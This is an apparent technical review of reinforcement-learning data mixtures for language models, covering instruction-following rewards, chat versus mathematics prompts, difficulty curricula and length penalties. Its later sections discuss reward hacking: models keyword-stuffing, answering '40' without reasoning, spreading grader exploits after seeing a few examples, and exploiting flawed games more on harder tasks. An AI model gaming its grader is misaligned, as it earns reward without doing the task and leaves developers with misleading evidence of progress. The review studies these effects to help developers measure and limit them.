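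The training templates were the 25 from IFEval and 29 new ones. The team also built IFBench, whose 300 prompts use 58 other templates. The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had finished supervised and preference training. In the last column, the reward also includes a preference score.

| Benchmark | Before | Constraint checks only | Constraint checks and preference score |
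|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (seen constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (unseen constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | not given |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | not given |

The 19-point gain on IFBench means the model passed about 57 more prompts, so it clearly learned something beyond the training templates, though it still failed more than half of the benchmark's prompts.

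More varied training data improved instruction following. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Drawing the numbers in the constraints from a wider range than the test range worked about as well as using the test range, and often better. Using a range that didn't overlap with the test range gave worse results.

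Reinforcement learning was also better than DPO on the same prompts, but mostly for familiar constraints. Starting from the same model, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7. On IFBench, the scores were 30.6 and 29.3, a difference of four prompts.

The training hurt chat performance, lowering the AlpacaEval score by 12 points. GPT-4.1 judged how well responses answered each request with the constraints removed, and it preferred the responses from before training. On the flower shop problem, one trained model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned the price. This makes sense because the reward gave no credit for solving the problem.

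Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a reward model. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. Suppose each of four constraints is worth one point. A response that stuffs in keywords to meet all four gets 3.5, while a good answer that meets three gets 4. Quality is worth one and a half constraints, so a good answer that met only two would score lower than the keyword-stuffed one. The bonus also restores a training signal to groups in which every rollout meets all the constraints.

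The combined reward recovered most of the loss in chat, but the model kept about 45% of the gain on IFEval and only 24% of the gain on IFBench. The paper understates this loss in instruction following by calling it slight. Some of the loss may come from shorter training, as this run lasted 1,100 steps and the team's runs typically took about 2,000. A different bonus or threshold might also balance chat and instruction following better, but the team reports only one setting.

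NVIDIA found the same conflict, so Nemotron-Cascade 2 trains instruction following before human preferences. The earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used the opposite order, and in early experiments with only a constraint verifier, instruction-following training undid some of what the model had learned from preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes joint training on verifiable tasks followed by a separate stage for human preferences, much as DeepSeek-R1 added its general prompts late. JetBrains avoided the problem by omitting a preference stage from Mellum 2's reinforcement learning. Kojic and colleagues explain that noise from a reward model could have dominated the training signal.

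### What chat prompts add to a mixture

Moving from mathematics to chat usually changes both the prompts and the grader, so it's hard to tell which causes an improvement. Yin and colleagues varied them separately in eight runs from Qwen3-4B-Base. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition mathematics, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and chat. In the mixed runs, half of the 5,000 prompts were chat. Every run used PPO for 60 steps, with 1,024 responses per step.

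A program graded mathematics answers, and a small model checked answers to the web questions against the reference answers. The alternative was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not given the reference answers. The first two score columns below are averages calculated from the published scores. The mathematics and science column covers MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, AIME 2024 to 2026 and GPQA Diamond, and the code column covers HumanEval and MBPP. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the two open-ended benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard.

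| Prompts and grader | Mathematics and science | Code | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 51.3 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 45.3 | 72.0 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 44.1 | 73.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 45.4 | 69.4 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 45.5 | 67.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half web with verifier, half chat with reward model | 45.5 | 71.5 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
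| Half mathematics with verifier, half chat with reward model | 46.4 | 70.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 46.2 | 68.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 46.3 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The eight trained models differ by at most 2.3 points in mathematics and science and 6.1 points in code, but by up to 31 points on AlpacaEval. Two runs of the half-mathematics, half-chat mixture with the same reward model differed by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, so the large gaps on that benchmark are not noise.

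Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much responses to a prompt can vary. A reward model scores two correct solutions to a competition problem similarly, so replacing the verifier with a reward model on these problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. The same replacement added 12.7 points with web questions, and adding chat prompts to the mixture raised scores further. The researchers suggest that chat training helps mathematics because a strong reward model may have learned to give higher scores to correct, well-reasoned responses.

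Including mathematics doesn't seem to have interfered with learning to chat. The team also ran chat training with only 3,000 prompts for 30 steps, which produced about 30,700 chat responses. The mixed runs produced the same number, since half of their responses were to chat prompts. The short chat run scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval, and the mixed run that used a verifier for mathematics scored 46.5. The mixed run therefore seems to have scored lower than the full chat run because it trained on fewer chat responses.

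AlpacaEval rose to 54.0 when the reward model also graded the mathematics half. The change of grader may not explain the whole gain, because the scale of the rewards also differed. When the team combined a verifier with the reward model, it divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. It didn't try other divisors, so a different one might have closed some of the gap.

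Training in sequence also worked. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval, while the reverse order scored 80.4 and 52.2. The model did slightly better at whichever task it was trained on first, but the differences are small. Both sequences had twice as much training as the mixed runs.

### How far the chat results extend

Much of the improvement in the table comes from starting with a base model. Training on mathematics with a verifier, without any chat data, produced 71% of the ArenaHard gain that chat training did. Every run taught the model, in part, to finish its answers. Before training, a quarter of its ArenaHard responses hit the length limit, compared with about 1% to 3% after either kind of training.

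The same may be true of mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while format errors were rare throughout, and concluded that the model reasoned better. But they counted responses that broke down into repetition as reasoning errors. They also reported no run with random rewards, which matters for a Qwen model because *Spurious Rewards* found large gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math.

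A test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct avoids some of these problems.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Here mathematics training barely improved chat, which strengthens the case that chat needs its own prompts and a reward model. Chat training matched mathematics training on MATH500, but each raised the score by less than four points. Repeating four of the runs on Qwen3-8B-Base gave the same broad pattern as the 4-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't depend on one model size.

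These results don't show that a reasoning model can skip mathematics training. The models answered without a separate thinking stage, and training limited them to 3,072 tokens. Even after mathematics training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged only 14.3% on AIME, compared with 11.7% after chat training. A reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens can gain far more from mathematics training, as DeepSeek's first reasoning stage showed.

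The chat scores also depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, chat training still beat mathematics training on ArenaHard, but by 7.7 points rather than 15.2. The study includes no test like IFEval, so it doesn't show whether the models with the best chat scores would also follow specific instructions, such as a word limit.

### Rubrics and judge models

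A reward model outputs a single score without explaining it. Some developers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. A rubric for the Hong Kong question might give three points for naming several places to stay, two for approximate prices and one for the districts, and subtract three for an invented hotel. A response with real places and prices but no districts would score five out of six. The developer can see that it lost a point for omitting the districts, but the judge model still needs accurate information about which hotels exist to detect invented ones.

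The approach also extends instruction following to constraints that a program can't check, such as writing in a friendly style. *VerIF* (2025) combines programs for checkable constraints with a judge model for the rest. The trained model scored 84.5 on IFEval with both and 74.7 without the judge, a surprisingly large drop given that programs check everything in IFEval. Replacing the judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered the score almost as much, to 76.9.

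*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) checked responses without programs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and another model judged whether responses met it. Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, reached 84.2 on IFEval with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 85.0 with a 120-billion-parameter one. Its mathematics scores also rose, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and about one problem on AIME 2024, although the training included no mathematics. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping*, by contrast, mathematics scores fell sharply after training on constraints alone. Checklists that cover more of the request may do less harm to other skills, but the two studies also differed in their models and training histories.

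Several graders can score the same response. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric, an overall score and code checks, and finds that all three together produce the highest and steadiest reward on IFEval during training. Since IFEval consists of constraints that code can check, the result is better evidence about instruction following than about writing.

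*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which presents a medical model, tests rubrics alongside verifiable tasks. It compares training Qwen3-8B-Base on 10,000 multiple-choice questions with a verifier, on 10,000 open-ended clinical tasks with rubrics, and on both sets together. HealthBench tests open-ended answers about health, and Medbullets consists of medical exam questions.

| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard questions | Medbullets |
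|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with a verifier | 24.2 | 3.2 | 64.5 |
| Clinical tasks with rubrics | 63.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 |

The developers report that the mixture gave the best overall balance and conclude that the two rewards complement each other. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports the same pattern in other work. But the mixed run had 20,000 prompts and the others had 10,000, so the extra data may explain some of its advantage. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which favors a model trained on rubrics.

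The 20-point gap on Medbullets contrasts with Yin and colleagues' finding that chat training matched mathematics training on verifiable tests. One likely reason is that their chat prompts ranged from computing to travel, while these rubrics covered only clinical tasks. Multiple-choice exams also require a particular answer format and a lot of factual recall, which open-ended clinical tasks may give little practice in. Developers of a specialised model should probably keep some verifiable questions from the same field in the mixture.

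## Easy queries and the spread of difficulty

A prompt can be easy because the model already answers it correctly nearly every time, or because it needs little or no reasoning, like a greeting. The two often go together, but a reasoning model may solve a competition problem in 16 out of 16 attempts and still need thousands of tokens each time. A request for a birthday message needs hardly any reasoning, but it has no pass rate because a reward model scores the responses.

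The usual filter drops prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, which removes only the first kind. Simple chat prompts pass the filter because a reward model's scores almost never tie, so these prompts keep changing the weights.

### Problems the model already solves

Developers usually measure pass rates before reinforcement learning and drop the problems that the model has mastered. *MiMo* (2025) describes how Xiaomi ran its fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model 16 times on each problem, then removed mathematics problems with a pass rate above 90% and coding problems solved all 16 times. After this and other filters, 100,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 coding problems remained. The mathematics threshold is strict, since at a pass rate of 95% most groups of 16 attempts still contain both correct and incorrect answers.

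As the model solves more problems, a filter like DAPO's wastes more compute on responses that it then discards. In Xiaomi's preliminary studies, permanently removing solved problems made the updates much less stable, so Xiaomi moved these problems to an "easy pool" and sampled from that pool with 10% probability. *MiMo* reports that the pool stabilised training and made sampling more efficient, but gives no figures for either effect.

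The pool probably works by catching errors on problems the model had already solved. If the pass rate on one of these problems slipped to 98%, about 28% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one failure. In a group with one failure and 15 successes, the failed response gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26. Training on solved problems therefore rarely changes the model, but it strongly discourages the errors that do occur.

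### Easy problems as a brake on length

Removing easy problems may also make answers longer. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that hard problems need long solutions, so a model trained mostly on them learns to associate length with reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics with a 16,384-token limit and no explicit length penalty. The first stage used a dataset with extra moderately easy problems, though they don't report the share of easy problems. They removed problems solved in all 16 trial attempts but kept the unsolved ones. A second, shorter stage used about 14,500 harder problems.

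In the table, Omni-MATH-Hard contains olympiad problems and GSM-Plus contains altered grade-school problems. The test limit was 42,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Score before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Tokens before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 4.6 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 29,642 | 12,380 | 11,612 |
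| MATH-500 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 8,882 | 6,926 | 6,290 |
| GSM-Plus | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 |
| IFEval | 38.6 | 39.9 | 39.5 | 2,074 | 2,013 | 1,950 |
| Average | 61.7 | 63.9 | 68.5 | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |

The average response became half as long, and most scores changed little. The 6.8-point rise in the average score comes entirely from Omni-MATH-Hard; the other five scores fell by 0.4 points on average. The starting model's score of 4.6 on Omni-MATH-Hard is suspiciously low, because SmolLM3-3B, a smaller and generally weaker model, scored 35.3. The starting model may often have failed to finish its answers.

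It's much less clear that the easy problems caused the shortening, because Bounhar and colleagues report no run without them. The token limit is a simpler explanation. Before training, the average AIME response was longer than the limit, so many of them would have been cut off and received no reward. Training under that limit would favor shorter answers whatever the mixture.

The response lengths fit this explanation better. They fell most on the hardest problems and rose slightly on GSM-Plus, where reducing over-thinking should have shortened them. They also kept falling in the second stage, when the problems got harder. The easy problems may still have contributed to the drop. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on easy problems alone led to shorter responses.

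### A difficulty target that moves

NVIDIA controlled difficulty separately from domain shares in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It removed prompts with a 100% pass rate and kept the domain ratios fixed in every batch. Within each domain, it sampled prompts according to a bell curve over pass rates. The mean of this curve fell steadily during training, so the batches shifted from mostly easier problems to mostly harder ones.

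A simplified version gives a prompt with pass rate p the relative weight

$$w_t(p) = \exp\left(-\frac{(p - \mu_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where μ is the target pass rate at step t and σ is the width of the curve. Suppose the target falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and σ is 0.2. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.8 has a weight of 1 at the start, 0.32 halfway through and 0.01 at the end. With σ at 0.4, it still has a weight of 0.32 at the end. The width therefore determines how much easy material stays in the mixture. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) uses a similar sampler for Countdown puzzles with two to five numbers, and describes a wider curve as a way to keep rehearsing neighbouring difficulty levels.

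NVIDIA measured the pass rates before reinforcement learning, so they go out of date as the model improves. A prompt that started at 0.3 may later pass most of the time. Lowering the target pass rate partly compensates for this. When progress levelled off, NVIDIA measured the rates again with the best checkpoint and built a new schedule. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) instead proposes adjusting the target difficulty continuously, raising it when the average reward exceeds a chosen success rate and lowering it when the reward falls short.

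NVIDIA compared its schedule with random sampling at the same domain ratios. It reports that the schedule gave stable learning across domains, while random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones effectively. The evidence is training curves from one comparison, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. NVIDIA kept the approach in *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). For Ultra's terminal-use specialist, it also remeasured difficulty whenever accuracy stopped rising.

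### Two sources of difficulty

Zhu and colleagues found that mixed difficulty beats an easy-to-hard schedule on synthetic logic problems, which seems to contradict NVIDIA's result. But their schedule moved in separate blocks, whereas NVIDIA's bell curve overlaps from one step to the next. Their mixture also covered every chosen level equally, while NVIDIA's random samples followed whatever spread of difficulty its datasets had.

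The study's main question was what makes a problem hard. Many of its problems describe people passing objects to one another. In these problems, depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, from one to ten. Environment complexity has six levels, and higher levels add other people, objects and exchanges that can distract the model. Pass rates don't show which of the two caused a failure, since a model may fail because the chain of events is long or because it follows the wrong chain.

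Combining the levels gives 60 types of problem. Zhu and colleagues first pretrained their model on the simplest ones, with depth up to four and complexity up to two. They then applied GRPO with 15 selections of problem types, using 220,000 problems each time. They measured progress mainly by whether at least one of 128 attempts at a problem had both the reasoning and the answer right.

Selections that covered both depth and complexity produced broader gains than those that extended only one. Selections limited to the highest levels generally did worse than those at middle levels. Deductive problems, which require the model to follow events forward, benefited more from depth than from complexity.

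In abductive problems, the model must work backwards to a missing event or starting fact. On these problems, the model got worse on average at levels left out of reinforcement learning, and the decline was statistically significant for six of the ten selections tested. For the other three kinds of reasoning, gains at left-out levels were about 50% to 70% as large as at the levels trained on.

Some of the drops in abductive reasoning performance occurred on problems close to the simple ones used in pretraining, when reinforcement learning no longer included those simple problems. This is direct evidence that a model can forget easy skills when the training mixture moves entirely to harder ones. However, the model was tiny, the problems were artificial, and the other kinds of reasoning held up much better.

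### Requests that need little reasoning

DeepSeek tried to prevent over-thinking with supervised examples. For DeepSeek-R1's cold start, a model wrote short answers to sums such as 1+1. In the second supervised stage, responses to greetings such as "hello" had no reasoning trace. DeepSeek still reported that the finished model reasoned too much about simple questions. One likely reason is that the accuracy reward in reinforcement learning was the same whether a correct answer took ten tokens or a thousand. Qwen3's fusion of thinking modes avoids part of the problem by letting users turn reasoning off.

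Preference training can make over-thinking worse. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on chat, responses grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning, although the reward model saw only the final answer. These prompts rarely needed long reasoning, so NVIDIA rewarded shorter responses within each group. For response i with reasoning length ℓᵢ, it computed

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

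It then subtracted the group's average w, multiplied the result by 0.5 and added it to the quality score. It applied the same formula to the length of the final answer.

Suppose four responses contain 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning. Their adjustments are +0.2, +0.1, 0 and −0.3. Quality scores run from about 1 to 5, so a clearly better response can still score highest despite its length. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer could each get another 0.5, but only if their quality was near the top of the group. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

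A weakness of the formula is that it stretches every group to the same range. If a group's only lengths are 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, their adjustments differ as much as they would for 1,000 and 10,000. Small differences in length can then outweigh small but real differences in quality.

Nemotron 3 Super also has a low-effort mode that users can select. Low-effort prompts made up 2% of its reinforcement learning prompts at first and 1% later. They came from mathematics, science and, initially, competitive programming, and the reward depended on both correctness and the number of tokens. NVIDIA reports that the mode improved across a wide set of benchmarks. A very small share of prompts may be enough to train a behaviour that the user requests, but this doesn't show that the model can identify simple questions on its own.

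### A length penalty that depends on difficulty

Pardinas and colleagues let the model's success on each problem determine how strongly to penalise length. They set a limit of L tokens, about 16,000, and applied a penalty only in a buffer of B tokens just below it. For a response of length l, the penalty is

$$P(l) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(L - B) - l}{B} & \text{if } L - B < l \le L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

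This falls from 0 at the start of the buffer to −1 at the limit. If R is the ordinary task reward, the final reward is

$$r = R + \lambda P(l)$$

A standard length penalty sets λ to 1 for every response. In Apriel-Reasoner, λ for a correct response is s, the fraction of the group's responses that are correct. The general formula raises s to a power γ, which the team set to 1. λ stays at 1 for incorrect responses and those cut off at the length limit.

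Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens and the buffer is 4,000, an invented width. A correct response then earns the following rewards:

| Length of a correct response | Standard penalty | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 16,000 tokens, finished | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Under the standard penalty, a correct response that needs the whole length limit earns 0, the same as a short wrong answer, even if it is the model's only success on a hard problem. Under the adjusted penalty, it earns 0.90, well above the short wrong answers.

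On an easy problem, a long correct answer is compared with shorter correct ones. Suppose a group of ten has eight short correct answers, one correct answer of 14,000 tokens and one short wrong answer. The short correct answers each get a reward of 1, the long one gets 0.55 and the wrong one gets 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the long correct answer an advantage of −0.97, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

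Compared with the standard penalty, the adjusted penalty raised the AIME 2025 score from 71.7 to 78.3 with 2% more tokens and the LiveCodeBench score from 67.7 to 70.8 with 6% more. GPQA rose by 0.9 points and MMLU-Pro by 1.7, each with about 28% more tokens. The AIME gain equals two problems, which is probably more than randomness in sampling answers can explain, though randomness in training could have contributed.

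Pardinas and colleagues also grouped the AIME problems by how often the model trained with the standard penalty solved them. On the hardest group, the adjusted penalty raised accuracy from 10% to 22% and the model used more tokens. On the easiest group, correct responses became 6% shorter. The adjustment was meant to produce this pattern, but the grouping exaggerates the accuracy gain. Problems on which the standard-penalty model was unlucky are more likely to fall in the hardest group, so another equally good model would tend to score higher there.

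The penalty does little directly to reduce over-thinking on simple questions. A 3,000-token response to a greeting is far below the buffer, so it isn't penalized. Average response length on MMLU-Pro still fell from 3,500 tokens before training to 1,900, so something else probably contributed. One possible cause is GSPO's averaging within each response, which favors short correct answers.

### What very hard problems teach

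Problems that the model solves very rarely can make training worse, while those it never solves give no useful signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests this by sorting mathematics problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each group. Medium problems gave the largest gains, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together gave larger gains than training on the full dataset, which suggests that the hard problems did harm.

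Lucky guesses could explain this. Suppose a model finds a valid solution to a very hard problem once in 1,000 attempts but guesses the correct answer once in 100. About ten of every eleven rewarded responses would then be guesses. A single correct response in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, whether the model solved the problem or guessed. On a problem that the model properly solves half the time, the same rate of guessing would account for only about 2% of the rewarded responses.

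The researchers looked for such cases by training on one problem at a time, using ten from each difficulty group. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. The effects of hard problems varied widely, and some left the model worse than before training. On one geometry problem, the model earned the reward by writing only "40", with no reasoning. Other rewarded responses were based on a misreading of the question or contained calculation errors.

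Training on a single problem exaggerates the danger, because an ordinary batch contains many other problems. *Spurious Rewards* also found that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve with random rewards, so the content of the easy and medium problems may have contributed little to the gains. This effect wouldn't explain why certain hard problems caused damage.

Some problems are hard only because the token limit is too low. Bounhar and colleagues found that a substantial number of the 256 problems their model had never solved within 16,000 tokens became solvable when they raised the limit to 42,000. Other problems have a wrong reference answer, so the verifier rewards only responses that give the same wrong answer. Xiaomi removed problems that more advanced reasoning models couldn't solve, which gets rid of many such errors but also some valid problems.

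Developers can also make hard problems more useful by changing the task or the reward. The difficulty study rewrote each hard problem by revealing its answer, hiding one of its numbers and asking the model to find that number. Training on the rewritten problems raised the average over five benchmarks from 30.9 to 36.9, about the same as the 36.7 from training on the full dataset. One problem could produce several rewrites, so some of the gain may come from having more prompts. For code, Xiaomi sorted tests by how often other models' programs passed them and gave partial credit for passing the easier ones.

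The answer-only shortcut resembles grader exploitation, because the model earns more reward without doing the reasoning the developer wants. But the difficulty study measured accuracy, not how often such shortcuts appeared at different shares of hard problems. None of these studies varied the share of easy or unsolvable problems and measured the rate of grader exploitation. Very hard problems could plausibly increase exploitation, since a model that almost never solves them may earn reward most often through a flaw in the grader.

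## How the mixture affects exploitation of graders

A model exploits its grader, which is also called reward hacking, when it raises its reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the task better. In over-optimisation, a more gradual form, the reward keeps rising after the model's work has stopped improving. The mixture can affect both because it determines which graders score the model and how often. Few experiments have varied the mixture and counted exploits, so most of the evidence is indirect.

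### When a shortcut spreads

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a shortcut only after the model has tried it and earned a reward, and that may take a long time. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit coding graders very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for flaws. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward without help.

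Supervised training can remove this barrier. *Countdown-Code* also reports fine-tuning models on about 15,600 samples, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) showed the exploit. The models still hardly ever used it when reinforcement learning began, but all of them learned it within 100 steps, and two reached rates of 80% to 90% during training. Recipes that use one stage's responses as training examples for the next therefore carry a risk. DeepSeek, for instance, kept about 600,000 of Dev2's responses because they had passed a check. If 1% had passed by exploiting a flaw in the check, the next model would have been trained on about 6,000 examples of the exploit.

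Whether a rare shortcut then spreads depends on how often the model's ordinary attempts succeed. Let f be the flaw rate, the fraction of a domain's prompts on which the shortcut fools the grader, and let p be the pass rate of ordinary attempts. While the shortcut is rare, the average reward in a group is about p. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a shortcut gets an advantage of 1 − p where it works and −p where it fails. On average, that is

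$$f(1-p) - (1-f)\,p = f - p$$

Training strengthens the shortcut when the share of flawed prompts is greater than the success rate of ordinary attempts. If 20% of prompts are flawed, training strengthens the shortcut when ordinary attempts succeed 10% of the time and weakens it when they succeed 50% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the model tries the shortcut equally often on every prompt and that flawed prompts are no easier than sound ones.

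How quickly a model learns to exploit a flawed grader depends on how often it is rewarded for doing so. Suppose each step has 512 rollouts, a quarter of them on code, and the model tries the shortcut once in every 1,000 code attempts. If 20% of code problems have a grader that accepts the shortcut, it earns a reward about once every 39 steps. Halving code's share of the rollouts makes that once every 78 steps. Halving the length of the run instead would also halve the total number of rewarded shortcuts.

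Filtering can increase the share of exploited prompts in the batch, because a single success through a shortcut keeps a group that filtering would otherwise remove.

Models may also try shortcuts more often on hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games with known flaws. In most cases, the models exploited the flaws more often as the games got harder. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. The models received no training in these tests, so the results don't show whether training on hard tasks would make this behaviour persist. Still, they give developers a reason to measure exploitation when shifting a mixture towards harder prompts.

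### Two opposed arguments about mixing

MiniMax argues that mixing protects against over-optimisation because every update reflects reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at once, so the model can't fit too closely to the rewards of one domain.

An invented example shows when this would work. Suppose code has a flaw rate of 20% and a pass rate of 10%, so a shortcut has an average advantage of +0.10. The developer then adds an equal number of mathematics problems, which the model solves half the time and on which the shortcut never works. Across the mixture, the flaw rate is now 10% and the pass rate is 30%, so the shortcut's average advantage falls to −0.20 and the model learns to use it less.

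This result assumes that the model tries the same shortcut in both domains. Guessing an answer without working it out is a shortcut the model can try in both, and mathematics problems with free-form answers would discourage it. But a shortcut that depends on how a coding task runs its tests has no counterpart in mathematics, so training on mathematics can't discourage it, and it still spreads on code at about half the speed. If the model also learns to recognise the flawed coding tasks and uses the shortcut only on those, the shortcut's average advantage there is +0.90.

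Every domain added to the mixture brings a grader with its own flaws, which is an argument against mixing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that the rate of these flaws varies widely. In 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the grader accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one. Simple attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks in another coding set and 9 of 112 in a third. An automated team of attackers failed on all 61 science tasks it tried, although that result is consistent with a true flaw rate of up to about 5%. Replacing science prompts with software repair prompts may therefore raise the average flaw rate, even if it makes the mixture more balanced.

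Chat adds another problem because its grader is usually a reward model or a judge model. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that verifiable rewards worked better alone than combined with a reward model's scores, which seemed to add noise. That experiment used both graders on the same responses, so it doesn't show what happens when a reward model scores only responses to chat prompts.

### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward

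DeepSeek observed over-optimisation with its helpfulness reward model. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* plots a run of about 700 steps in which the reward rose while the trained model's success rate on Codeforces programming problems fell. The fall was at most about eight percentage points, since the chart's success-rate axis runs only from 28% to 36%.

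DeepSeek interprets this as reward hacking, in which the model learned to produce responses that a biased reward model overrated. Forgetting could also explain the chart. The helpfulness reward model doesn't grade programming contests, and a model trained mostly on chat could lose some coding skill even with a perfect reward model. The supplement doesn't give the run's mixture or any independent rating of its chat responses. Human ratings would have shown whether the responses stopped improving as the reward rose.

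DeepSeek kept preference training to 400 steps to limit exploitation of the reward model. It had also tried to remove length bias from the reward model by making the preferred and rejected responses in its training data similar in length. Retraining a reward model to repair it during reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as one reason for using verifiers on reasoning tasks.

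Penalising the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself is another way to limit over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested this by training against one reward model and measuring quality with another, the gold model. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier. But at any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty's strength, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

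In *Tulu 3*, weaker penalties let the model drift further, and more drift usually came with a lower average score across benchmarks, but in one set of runs the model that drifted furthest had the highest average. On mathematics, more drift didn't necessarily bring more reward. Ai2 later dropped the penalty for Olmo 3 and reports that this doesn't lead to over-optimisation. These results don't support a single best setting for the penalty.

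If the penalty has the same strength in every domain, making it strong enough to protect a weak chat grader would also slow learning in mathematics, where the grader may be sound. Limiting the number of chat prompts reduces exposure to the weak grader without holding back the other domains. DeepSeek also replaced its reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps in the first reinforcement learning stage, so the penalty could slow the model's drift but couldn't keep it close to where it started.

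### Olmo 3's mixed and single-domain runs

Ai2 compared mixed training with training on one domain at a time. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of about 105,000 prompts for Ai2's reasoning models. The set was 29% instruction following, 29% mathematics, 22% code and 20% general chat. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, scored the chat responses between 0 and 1, sometimes against a reference answer. Programs graded responses in the other three domains.

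When Ai2 trained a 7-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. When trained on the full mixture, the model reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high.

In Ai2's experiments, models trained on only one domain (general chat, instruction following or mathematics) earned more training reward in that domain than a model trained on a mixture. Yet the mixed model did about as well or better on the benchmarks. Ai2 suggests that mixing may reduce over-optimisation and prevent some reward hacking.

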